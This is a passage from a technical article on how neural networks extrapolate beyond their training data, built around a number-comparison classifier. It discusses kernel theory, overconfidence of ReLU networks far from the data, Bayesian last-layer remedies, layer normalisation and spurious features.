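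f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

where the coefficients α make f match all n training targets. For one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle θ between them:

K(x, x′) = |x||x′| × [2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ] / 2π

In this regime, the hidden units' weight vectors barely change direction during training, unlike those in the networks Lyu and colleagues studied, which started with very small weights.

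### Straight lines outside the data

Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that along any ray from the origin, the network's score approaches a straight line. At distance t, its slope is within about 1/t of a constant, which can differ from ray to ray, up to a factor that depends on the training data. Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a ray, but the theorem also gives the rate. At distance t, the biases tilt the boundary between active and inactive units by an angle of about 1/t, so only about that fraction of the units still has to switch.

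In experiments, the networks' predictions began to follow straight lines almost at the edge of the training data. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on inputs up to 0.5 or 1 from the origin, in one, two or eight dimensions. For more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they drew 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each. R², the share of variation that the line explained, was always above 0.99. R² measures only how straight the predictions are, so a line with the wrong slope would score just as well.

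The networks extrapolated linear targets well across many settings but failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable settings, they also extrapolated |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is linear along every ray from the origin but not overall. Changing the activation function changed which targets the networks could extrapolate. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate a tanh function if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks whose units square their input could extrapolate a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

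These straight lines describe behaviour on large inputs. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found quadratic behaviour when the test input is very close to the origin. Extrapolating into a gap in the training data around zero is therefore different from extrapolating beyond the largest training input.

### What the examples must cover

Lemma 1 shows that 2d training examples can be enough for a network to learn a linear target in d dimensions exactly. The examples are d inputs at right angles to one another and their opposites. If the target is x − y, for instance, a network trained on (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) computes x − y exactly for all x and y.

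Xu and colleagues prove this by solving a constrained optimisation problem, but the kernel formula gives a shorter proof. An example x′ and its opposite −x′ have opposite targets, so by symmetry their coefficients are α and −α. Together they contribute α[K(x, x′) − K(x, −x′)] to the learned function, and by the formula the bracket reduces to x·x′. The learned function is therefore linear, and only one linear function fits d independent examples.

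This cancellation fails without the opposites. An ordinary linear model could recover x − y from two examples in different directions. The table shows what the kernel formula gives for a wide ReLU network without biases.

| Training examples | Score at (−1, 0) | Score at (1, −1) | Score at (−10, −15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value of x − y | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and their opposites | −1 | 2 | 5 |
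| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −0.19 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.07 | 1.30 | −0.66 |

The network in the last row places −1 above 0 and −15 above −10, although it compares all positive numbers correctly.

Theorem 2 gives a more practical condition. Suppose the region the examples come from includes a connected part that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube around the origin. The learned function then converges to the linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows. When Xu and colleagues removed this coverage, either by holding one input constant or by restricting some inputs to negative values, the error outside the training range was much larger.

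The pairs from 0 to 99 lie in one quadrant of the plane, so the training data has no examples from the other three. Subtracting 49.5 from both numbers, as for Lyu and colleagues' theorem, also fixes this because it centers the data on the origin. Faber and Wattenhofer's range from −10 to 9 already covered all directions from the origin. The missing quadrants matter most for tests with negative numbers, because a network without biases that gives the right score at a training pair is also right at every larger multiple of that pair.

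An input that never varies is a more serious problem. Suppose y is 50 in every training pair. The labels then fit the rules "x is greater than y" and "x is greater than 50" equally well. For a linear score w₁x + w₂y + b, the data constrain only the sum 50w₂ + b, not w₂ and b separately. Gradient descent from zero keeps w₂ at 50 times b and approaches the score x − 0.9996y − 0.02, whose boundary happens to be close to the diagonal. Subtracting the average from each input before training, as is common, makes y zero in every pair, so its weight stays at zero. The boundary is then the vertical line x = 50, and the classifier wrongly labels 10,000 as greater than 10,001.

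The idea of coverage also applies to networks whose kernel changes during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) sums the kernel over the whole of training and predicts failure where a test input's gradient points in directions that the training gradients did not cover. In a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, the gradients for these digits formed separate clusters, while the gradients for 5 to 9 remained mixed.

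### A class needs only the sign of the score

Xu and colleagues' theorems assume squared loss, one hidden layer, unlimited width and infinitely small steps. They also assume that training supplies the true score, such as x − y. A classifier's training labels show only which number is greater, and the logistic loss keeps its weights growing, so its kernel cannot stay fixed forever. The theorems therefore do not cover networks trained on the comparison task.

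Classification is easier in one respect, because only the sign of the score matters. In the table above, the network trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives scores that are far too small, but their signs are correct for every pair of numbers. Its two training examples are the same pair in opposite orders, which keeps the boundary on the diagonal. Similarly, no ReLU network can keep approximating x² − y² as the inputs grow, but four units can compute |x| − |y|, which has the same sign as x² − y² everywhere.

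The distinction mattered when Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues tried to replace a trained network with a formula in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026). The network classified snapshots of an 8 × 8 grid of atoms, each with spin up or down, as coming from before or after a change in the system's behaviour. It reached 99.14% accuracy and ended up relying only on the average spin.

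Cybiński and colleagues first searched for formulas that reproduced the network's full score. Several gave almost the same classification accuracy, although their R² on held-out snapshots ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. On artificial snapshots with nearly all spins aligned, which were unlike the training data, R² was between 0.56 and 0.85. They then fitted only the boundary, a threshold of 0.387 on the average spin. This threshold matched the network's classes on every artificial snapshot in all three families. A related network predicted a continuous quantity, so it had no boundary to fit, and no formula for it was simple, accurate and reliable outside the training data.

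The result measures agreement with the network, not with the true state of the atoms. The test of the threshold was also easy. Each artificial snapshot was a fixed pattern with four of its 64 spins flipped at random, which changes the average spin by at most 0.125. The average therefore stayed at 0.875 in absolute value for the aligned family and within 0.125 of zero for the alternating family. Most other thresholds between those values would also have passed. An equally easy test for the comparison task would use widely different numbers.

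### Targets that are not half-planes

Far from the data, a ReLU network's predicted class stops changing along almost every ray. Its predictions there can be correct only if the target's labels also stop changing along almost every ray. Some targets that are not half-planes meet this condition.

A network trained to separate the inside of a disc from the outside is correct far out if its score falls in every direction, because every ray eventually leaves the disc and stays outside it. This holds even though the true score, such as 1 − x² − y², is quadratic. The network can only approximate the disc's edge, because the network's boundary is a polygon. *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Seck and colleagues, 2023) defines the closing number as the number of units needed to enclose a region. In the plane, it is three for units that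 respond on one side of a line, two for units that respond near a line, and one for units that respond near a point. Even with enough units, the learned region can extend indefinitely to the left if all the training examples outside the disc lie to its right.

**Equality.** Lau and colleagues propose a classifier called an equality separator for targets such as x = y, where one class lies on a line. It puts points on or very near a hyperplane in one class and all other points in the other. A single line can solve XOR this way, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both lie on x + y = 1 and the other two points do not. In the plane, equality separators can produce every labelling of some set of five points, whereas ordinary lines can do so for at most three.

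A ReLU network can represent the same rule for integers with the score ½ − max(0, x − ay) − max(0, by − x), which is exact when a and b are both 1. Small errors in a and b have different effects:

- If both are 1.001, the strip where the score is positive turns away from the diagonal, and the network labels all equal pairs above 500 as unequal.
- If a = 1.001 and b = 0.999, the strip widens into a wedge, and the network labels (10,010, 10,000) as equal.
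- If a = 0.999 and b = 1.001, the strip closes at 250, and the network labels every pair beyond that as unequal.

A test on random pairs would hardly reveal the first and last of these errors, because almost all random pairs are unequal. Faber and Wattenhofer's plain networks did even worse, as they always answered "not equal".

Integers alternate between even and odd without end. With a single input and one hidden layer of k ReLUs, a network's score has at most k + 1 straight pieces and can change sign at most k + 1 times, so the network needs at least 98 units to label 0 to 99 correctly. Beyond the last sign change, it gives every integer the same label and is right half the time. A deeper network needs fewer units, but its score still changes sign only a finite number of times. Rocha and colleagues make the same point about a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent the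 sawtooth exactly, but after training on three teeth it will not continue with the other 47, because nothing in the data shows where they are.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained networks on labels that repeat with period P. The networks read sequences of random symbols, but the correct label at position t depended only on the remainder when t is divided by P. A random table assigned each remainder one of 256 labels. The training sequences had length 4P, with P set to 64, 256 or 512. With standard sinusoidal position codes, three architectures made no errors within the training range but were wrong 98% to 99% of the time beyond it. Random guessing would be wrong 99.6% of the time.

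When Aguilar and colleagues instead gave the position as

(sin 2πt/P, cos 2πt/P)

the error beyond the training range was at most 0.2% for every architecture and period. These coordinates place t and t + P at the same point on a circle, so every new position coincides with one from training. For parity, P is 2, and the second coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A threshold at zero then separates them for integers of any size.

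The period must be very accurate, for the same reason that the diagonal's slope must be. If the frequency is off by a fraction δ, the coordinate for parity has the wrong sign once t exceeds about 1/(2δ). An error of one part in a million causes failure from about t = 500,000 onward.

### Functions that agree only on the training window

The circle works because someone knew that the labels repeat. Aguilar and colleagues argue that training data often cannot supply such knowledge. Their example is the sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which differ by less than 1.1% between −π and π but diverge quickly outside that interval. They trained two networks on the sine over that interval and tested them between π and 3π. The first network, which took x as its input, had an error of 0.3% inside the interval and 155.9% outside. The second, which took (sin x, cos x), had an error of 0.3%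 both inside and outside. But if the polynomial had been the true function, the second network's error outside the interval would have been 99.8%.

Their Proposition 1 describes how noise can hide such a difference. Suppose two candidate functions differ by ε on average (in root mean square) over the training window, and each measurement has random noise of size σ. For any method that chooses between them using n examples from the window, the chance of a correct choice, in the worse of the two cases, is at most

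Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of σ, this is 52% for 100 examples and 69% for 10,000. Class labels can hide a difference without any noise. For example, no number of copies of the pairs from 0 to 99 would distinguish the diagonal from the line y = 1.005x.

The sine example had no noise, so the proposition does not apply to it, and a perfect method could have distinguished the two functions. Ordinary cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, still led to the wrong features in 56 of 300 trials. Testing on a strip just beyond the training window led to the correct choice every time. This would help much less in the comparison task, where the candidate lines move apart slowly. Training on numbers up to 89 and testing on numbers up to 99 would reduce the largest possible slope error of a line through the origin only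 from about 0.0114 to 0.0102.

Aguilar and colleagues call a transformation of the inputs a feature map. Mapping inputs onto the circle turns extrapolation into interpolation because new inputs land where there is already training data. The difference x − y does the same for pairs near the diagonal. It maps (10,000, 10,001) to −1, a value shared by 99 of the training pairs. It maps (10,000, 5) to 9,995, which is outside the training range but far from the boundary.

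Taking logarithms brings large inputs closer to the training range, but not inside it. Aguilar and colleagues used logarithms to predict planets' orbital periods from their distance to their star and the star's mass. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of distance and mass. They trained on planets within half the Earth's distance from the Sun and tested on more distant ones. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, not much better than the 79.0% for raw inputs, so the logarithms helped mainly when the model extrapolated in a straight line.

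Taking logarithms makes the precision problem worse for the comparison task. It reduces 10,000 to 9.2, only twice the largest training value on the same scale, but it also reduces the gap between 10,000 and 10,001 to 0.0001. A line through the origin then needs a slope error below about 0.00001 to separate the two, compared with 0.0001 for the raw numbers.

A feature map can also help with complex inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network to recognise tumours in tissue from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, which stained its samples differently. When they converted all images to a common stain, the network scored a random tumour image above a random normal one 98% of the time, up from 75%.

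A partly correct map can extrapolate worse than no map. On an artificial task with four periodic inputs, mapping only some of them to circles gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the training range, compared with 0.35 for no map. In a related test, a map with a 10% error in frequency had a slightly lower error than the correct map inside the training range, but an error about thirty times higher outside it. Even the correct map needed roughly 4^d examples for d inputs.

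Xu and colleagues apply the same idea inside a neural network. The shortest distance to a point on a road map is the smallest sum, across its neighbouring points, of the shortest distance to the neighbour and the length of the connecting road. If the neural network has a built-in step that takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn the sum, which is linear. Networks built this way extrapolated better to new graphs than networks that had to learn the minimum, if the training graphs were varied enough.

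### Whether extrapolation requires an exact rule

Rocha and colleagues propose a more general principle called exactness at inference. Under this principle, a model generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if it computes with a representation structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. A good approximation is not enough, because fitting establishes its accuracy only where there are training data.

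They support this with cases where networks succeed and fail as the principle predicts. A ReLU network trained on both sides of the bend in |x| extrapolates that function almost without error, but it cannot extrapolate x². They also cite a program-learning system by Evans and Grefenstette, which trained on the integers from 0 to 6 and produced a discrete program that worked for integers of any size. Another test used networks that receive only the distance r from the origin and predict 1/r². Their error was 0.049 on the training distribution and 0.046 at unseen angles, which cannot affect the input, but 4.88 at unseen distances.

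The main experiment used the function sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter ring between radius 1 and 2.2, and the test points lay between radius 2.2 and 4, so x² + y² ranged from 1 to 4.84 in training and from 4.84 to 16 in the test. A search over algebraic formulas recovered the function exactly. Because the sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, test points with x² + y² between 7.28 and 11.12, or above 13.57, repeated function values from training. These points made up 56.3% of the test set. On them, the recovered formula had an error of about 10⁻¹⁶, while a group of six neural networks had an error of 4.43, even though the function stays between −1 and 1.

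The training data, together with the period, therefore determined more than half of the distant answers, and the networks still got them badly wrong. That share, 56.3%, follows from the chosen radii and would change with a different outer radius, so it is not a measure of accuracy. Anyone who accepts the whole formula can also answer the other 43.7%. The search also depended on human knowledge, because its list of allowed operations included the sine. Without the sine, the best formula fitted the training data much worse. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence and argue that it applies to every known system that extrapolates exactly.

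For classifiers, the principle is too strong. The perceptron's line y = 4x/3 differs from the true rule, but it correctly classifies (10,000, 5) and most other pairs of large numbers. Rocha and colleagues reply that their principle concerns what a model computes, not its accuracy, and that applying a threshold to a fitted score leaves the boundary approximate. They would accept a counterexample only if it were a continuous system without a threshold whose output exactly matched the truth on a deliberately difficult test. This excludes any classifier whose score has the right sign but is inexact.

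The principle does hold for a slightly tilted line if an opponent can choose the test pairs, because the line will misclassify consecutive integers that are large enough. But only the boundary has to be exact, not the score. The wide network trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (−10, −15) a score of 0.56 instead of 5, yet it classifies every pair correctly.

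## Scores and confidence far from the data

The sign of a classifier's score determines the predicted class, but many applications also use the size of the score as a measure of confidence. Under the logistic loss, a score s stands for a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the positive class is correct. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)). It is 50% on the decision boundary and approaches 100% as the score grows in either direction.

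With the score x − y, the pair (20, 10) has a score of 10 and a confidence of 99.995%. The pair (2,000, 1,000) lies in the same direction from the origin, but its score is 1,000. Its confidence falls short of 1 by less than 10⁻⁴³⁴, which a computer rounds to zero. The pair (10,001, 10,000) is even farther from the origin, but its confidence is only 73%, the same as for (2, 1).

### Confidence along a ray

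Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost any input x, a ReLU network's confidence at αx approaches 1 as α grows. The result holds for any number of classes, where the network computes one score fₖ for each class k and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights within an activation region, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce identical weights.

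The proof first shows that a ray from the origin eventually stays in one activation region. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it, and there are only finitely many to pass through. In the last region, each class's score is a straight-line function of α. Suppose class 1 has the steepest line, and let gₖ > 0 be the amount by which its slope exceeds that of class k. The confidence is then

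1 / (1 + Σ e^(cₖ − αgₖ))

where the sum runs over the other classes and the cₖ are constants. Every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, so the confidence approaches 1.

"Almost any" excludes rays along which two classes' scores tie for the steepest slope. In the comparison task, the diagonal x = y is such a ray. If the score is exactly x − y, it is zero everywhere on the diagonal, so the confidence stays at 50%.

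Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. This cannot prevent overconfidence far from the data, where the scores can keep growing while the constant stays fixed. With a constant of 10, scores of (200, 100) give the same confidence as (20, 10) did before scaling.

The theorem does not specify how far out an input must be. Hein and colleagues measured this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28, depending on the training images. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to forecasts from brain scans and reports limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed data.

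### Inputs that belong to neither class

Rising confidence is harmless in the comparison task if the boundary is accurate, because the answers are correct (2,000 is greater than 1,000). If the boundary is tilted, the network also becomes more confident in its wrong answers. With the score x − 1.01y, the pair (10,001, 10,000) scores −99, so the network is almost certain, wrongly, that 10,001 is not greater than 10,000.

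Even an accurate boundary does not help with an input that belongs to neither class. Suppose the score x − y separates two species of flower by the length x and width y of their petals in millimetres. The pair (20, 10) describes a plausible petal. The pair (2,000, 1,000) describes a petal two metres long, so it is probably a recording error, but the classifier assigns it to the first species with a confidence of 100%. The probabilities of the two species must sum to 1, so the classifier cannot give "neither" any probability. Rejecting inputs with low confidence would make this worse by discarding the small petal (2, 1) and keeping the two-metre one.

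Valdenegro-Toro (2026) argues in his lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model should indicate when it cannot make a correct prediction, and says that most models in use cannot do this.

A network can also be highly confident on unfamiliar images whose pixel values are within the normal range. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 83% on noise. When they searched near each noise image for the image that made the network most confident, the average rose to 100%.

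They therefore added noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on them. This lowered confidence on ordinary noise, but for three of the four image datasets the network was still at least 94% confident when the noise images were altered slightly to maximise its confidence. Their stronger method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), searches for these altered images during training and penalises confident answers on them.

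| Training images | Confidence on worst-case noise, ordinary | Confidence on worst-case noise, ACET | Scaling factor for 99.9%, ordinary | Scaling factor for 99.9%, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 16.2% | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 100% | 10.1% | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 11.2% | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 1.3% | 9.9 | 9.9 |

ACET barely changed the test error. It usually moved the overconfident region further from the data but could not remove it, because an ACET network is still a ReLU network. ACET also did little to reduce confidence on images that resemble the training data. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show different kinds of objects, was 76% with or without ACET.

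### Averaging over uncertain weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) found a remedy that does cap confidence at any distance, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They replace each weight in the last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on its trained value, and average the predicted probability over these distributions. The spread comes from how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights, so the network needs no retraining. If the last layer's inputs are φ, its average weights μ and their covariance matrix Σ, the averaged probability is close to that of an ordinary classifier with the score

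z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so z approaches a limit. The denominator is always positive, so z has the same sign as the original score and the decision boundary does not move.

For example, suppose the two weights in the score x − y are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score then becomes (x − y)/√(1 + 0.0039(x² + y²)).

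| Pair | Confidence with fixed weights | Confidence with uncertain weights |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 73% | 73% |
| (20, 10) | 99.995% | 99.7% |
| (2,000, 1,000) | 100% | 99.92% |
| (10,001, 10,000) | 73% | 50.03% |

The last row is the most useful result for comparing numbers. Uncertainty in the weights makes the slope uncertain, and at 10,000 a tiny change in slope would reverse the answer. The classifier still answers correctly, but its confidence is close to that of a guess. The two-metre petal remains a problem because the cap on its confidence is high. Lowering that cap requires more uncertainty in the weights, which also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

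This trade-off appeared in Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments with two-class image tasks. On noise images scaled up by a factor of 100, average confidence fell from at least 98.8% to 51–68%. It also fell on ordinary test images, from 94–100% to 67–81%. With ten MNIST classes and noise scaled up by 2,000, treating only the last layer as uncertain left confidence at 99.9%, while one version that treated every layer as uncertain reduced it to 56%. These tests favour the method somewhat, because Kristiadi and colleagues used noise images to choose the amount of uncertainty.

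Another approach estimates separately how familiar an input is. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to changes, measures the density of training examples around the network's internal representation of an input. Its supporting theorem reuses Hein and colleagues' observation about rays. In the last region along a ray, the representation moves away in a straight line, so the density around it falls to zero for almost every direction.

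Hein and colleagues also describe a type of network whose confidence falls far from the data without any such addition. A radial basis function network uses units of the form e^(−γ|x − xᵢ|²), which approach zero as x moves away from a stored training point xᵢ. Far from all the stored points, every class becomes equally likely. This would suit the two-metre petal, but it would also give (10,000, 5) a confidence of 50%.

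### Units that flatten out

Sigmoid and tanh units limit the score in a different way, because their outputs level off for large inputs. For example, a score of 8σ(z) − 4, where σ is the sigmoid function, stays between −4 and 4, so the confidence never exceeds 98.2%. But far along most rays, the confidence stays near that maximum instead of falling.

The flattening destroys information about near-diagonal pairs. Suppose a sigmoid unit has the input z = x − 1.001y. Its input is −9 at (10,001, 10,000) and about −11 at (10,000, 10,001), so the slope error puts both orders on the same side of the boundary, and the outputs are 0.00012 and 0.00002. With numbers ten times larger, the inputs are −99 and −101, and both outputs are below 10⁻⁴². If the slope error has the opposite sign, both outputs at that scale round to exactly 1. A linear unit with the same tilt would still give outputs that differ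 by 2, which later layers might use to recover the order. A saturated sigmoid unit leaves almost no difference for them to use, which is consistent with the constant answers of Faber and Wattenhofer's sigmoid networks.

The level at which a network flattens out also depends on its units, not on the true function. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with 64 sigmoid units. The function equals 9 at both ends of that range, but outside it the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

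A single GELU unit computes zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and flattens on one side only. But Rocha and colleagues' GELU network for x² grew in both directions because its units had input weights of both signs. The 34 units with positive weights produced a slope of 5.50 far to the right, and the 30 with negative weights produced a slope of −5.93 far to the left. Of 15 networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. The other network had only positive input weights, so its output flattened on the left.

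Two units are enough to show why:

GELU(z) + GELU(−z) = z(2Φ(z) − 1)

which approaches |z| in both directions. Subtracting the second unit instead of adding it gives exactly z. A GELU network can therefore compute x − y without error, just as a ReLU network can, and its confidence grows with distance in the same way.

### What layer normalisation does to size

Many modern networks contain layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied its effect in infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on squared error. They proved that without normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit, but with at least one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the output stays bounded for every training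 set. Both results concern the output averaged over random starting weights.

Like Xu and colleagues' results, the proof relies on the neural tangent kernel K. The average trained output at x is a weighted sum of the values K(x, xᵢ), which in an ordinary ReLU network grow with the size of x. Ziomek and colleagues show that one normalisation layer keeps K(x, x) below some constant C for every x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

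|K(x, xᵢ)| ≤ √(K(x, x) K(xᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ C

so the weighted sum is bounded too. The guarantee depends on training as well as on the design. They also construct a network with layer normalisation for which some weights fit the training data as well as possible and still give outputs as large as one likes.

Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, predictions from the networks without normalisation continued in roughly straight lines, while predictions from those with it soon levelled off. Levelling off is wrong for the straight line, and the researchers acknowledge that a bounded prediction may still be incorrect.

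Normalisation did help on two practical tasks. For proteins with a larger surface area than any in training, a network predicting a measure of structural difference explained 50% of the variation with normalisation and 31% without. For proteins of sizes seen in training, the figures were about 60% and 58%. The other task was to estimate age from photographs of people outside the four ethnic groups in the training data. The best normalised network explained 47% of the variation, and every normalised network did better than the one without normalisation. That test uses unfamiliar faces rather than larger inputs, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of distance from the training data.

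When comparing numbers, the effect of normalisation depends on where it is applied. Applied directly to the pair (x, y), it subtracts the mean (x + y)/2, which leaves (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2, and then divides by the standard deviation |x − y|/2. The result is (1, −1) if x is greater and (−1, 1) if y is greater. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) points out that normalised vectors always lie on a fixed ellipsoid. With two entries and no further scaling, only these two points are possible. Normalisation therefore solves the comparison task for numbers of any size, apart from rounding.

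Normalising a hidden vector usually has the opposite effect. Suppose a hidden layer outputs (x, y, 0), and the score is the first normalised entry minus the second. The score then equals x − y divided by the standard deviation of the three entries. When x and y are both close to n, that standard deviation is about 0.47n, so the score is about 2.1/n for (n + 1, n) and about −2.1/n for (n, n + 1). The score therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, from 0.0215 at (99, 98) to 0.0002 at (10,001, 10,000).

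The signs are still correct, but a small offset can now cause errors. If the next layer adds 0.01 to the score, the network still classifies every training pair from 0 to 99 correctly, but it gets every pair (n, n + 1) wrong once n is above about 212. Without normalisation, an offset of 0.01 would never affect a pair of integers. Normalisation divides by a quantity that grows with n, so the offset in effect changes the slope of the boundary, which becomes roughly x = 0.995y. This does not happen if the common size of the two numbers adds the same amount to every entry of the hidden layer, because subtracting the mean then removes that amount.

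Normalisation also stops confidence from growing along a ray. In this example without the offset, (20, 10) and (2,000, 1,000) both have a score of 1.22 and a confidence of 77%. The network no longer classifies the two-metre petal with certainty, but it gives a normal petal the same output.

### Normalisation in transformers

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) examines a related limit in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A final normalisation just before the output bounds a transformer's output whatever the input, but the internal normalisation layers do not, because residual connections carry an unnormalised copy of the data around them.

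In one experiment, small transformers were trained to infer a polynomial from example points in the input and predict its value at a new point. For straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, their mean squared error was 0.000009. When the coefficients ranged from −10 to 10, the error was 27, compared with about 44 for always answering zero. Ordinary least squares still found the lines exactly from the same examples.

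The bound was only part of the cause, since a transformer trained without the final normalisation still had an error of 36 on the wider range. Naim and colleagues found a second problem in attention, the step that sets how much weight each position in the input receives. When the new point could lie up to nine times further out than in training, the first layer's attention concentrated on average on the equivalent of about 1.8 positions. Flattening the attention weights did not restore accuracy, so this concentration may not be the whole explanation either.

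### Drift towards a constant answer

Other experiments found that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which seems to contradict the theorem about rays. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared networks' predictions with the best constant answer, the single output that minimises the training loss regardless of input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. Across eight image and text datasets, predictions moved closer to the best constant answer as the test data became easier to distinguish from the training data.

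They traced this to the later layers, whose weights respond strongly to only a few directions. Unfamiliar images produce internal representations that lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The biases then determine most of the output, which ends up close to the best constant answer. Networks with layer normalisation showed similar trends.

The two results concern different ways of moving away from the training data. Hein and colleagues make an input larger without changing its direction, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly blur, rotate or replace images without making the pixel values larger. Hein and colleagues observed both effects on MNIST. Average confidence was 99% on digits but only 46% on noise within the normal range of pixel values. Multiplying random noise by 1.5 was typically enough to raise confidence to 99.9%.

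In the comparison task, hidden units with weights proportional to (1, −1) are insensitive only to movement along the diagonal. This is an advantage because such movement does not change the correct answer.

Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. Images that Kang and colleagues altered to mislead an MNIST network produced stronger internal signals and predictions further from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photos of faces also moved an age-estimation network's predictions away from the constant, possibly because the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

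Where the drift does occur, the training task can be chosen so that the constant answer is to decline. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong class and 0 for declining to answer, an option ordinary classifiers lack. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so a network that predicts these averages will decline. The trained networks declined more often as the images became less like the training data.

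The later paper *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a language model, but with a different constant. The researchers finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to questions beyond the model's knowledge were always B or C, equally often. On new questions, the model's predictions came closer to an even split between B and C as the subject became less familiar. The fallback therefore came from the unfamiliar training examples, not from the training set as a whole.

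They then used short factual questions and changed the answers to the unfamiliar ones to "I don't know". The model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, the model gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

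## Boundaries that rest on the wrong feature

A straight boundary can fit every training example, have a large margin and still depend on a spurious feature. Suppose each pair in the comparison task has a third input, z, which in training equals k when x is greater and −k otherwise. The scores x − y and z then both classify every training pair correctly, and so does any sum of the two with positive weights.

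Swapping x and y also reverses z, so the averaging argument for swapped pairs still applies. It gives x and y equal and opposite weights and leaves no offset, which makes the max-margin score w(x − y) + vz. A pair whose numbers differ by g has a correct score of wg + vk. The closest pairs, with g = 1, must reach a score of 1, so training minimises

2w² + v², subject to w + vk = 1

The solution has v = 2kw, so the score is proportional to

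(x − y) + 2kz

With k = 5, using the feature z raises the margin from 0.71 to 5.05. If z later has the wrong sign, it subtracts 2k² = 50 from the correct score g, which is the difference between the numbers. The classifier is then right only when the numbers differ by more than 50.

| Numbers up to | Size of z in the test | Gap needed when z flips | Random pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 75% |
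| 10,000 | 5 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 75% |

If z stays the same size, the flip acts like an offset error of 50 and affects a smaller share of random pairs as the numbers grow. If z grows in proportion to the numbers, the flip acts like a slope error, and the classifier gets three quarters of random pairs wrong at any scale. It gets consecutive integers wrong in every row. If z is always zero in the test, the boundary is the exact diagonal and the classifier makes no mistakes.

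The units of z matter too. With k below 0.71, a flip could never change the answer for two different integers. But many training pipelines divide each input by its standard deviation, which removes the difference between a small z and a large one. For numbers from 0 to 99 the standard deviation is about 28.9, so this step has the same effect as setting k to 28.9. A flipped pair then needs a gap of more than 1,666, which no pair in the training range has.

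### A few counterexamples, and why they may not help

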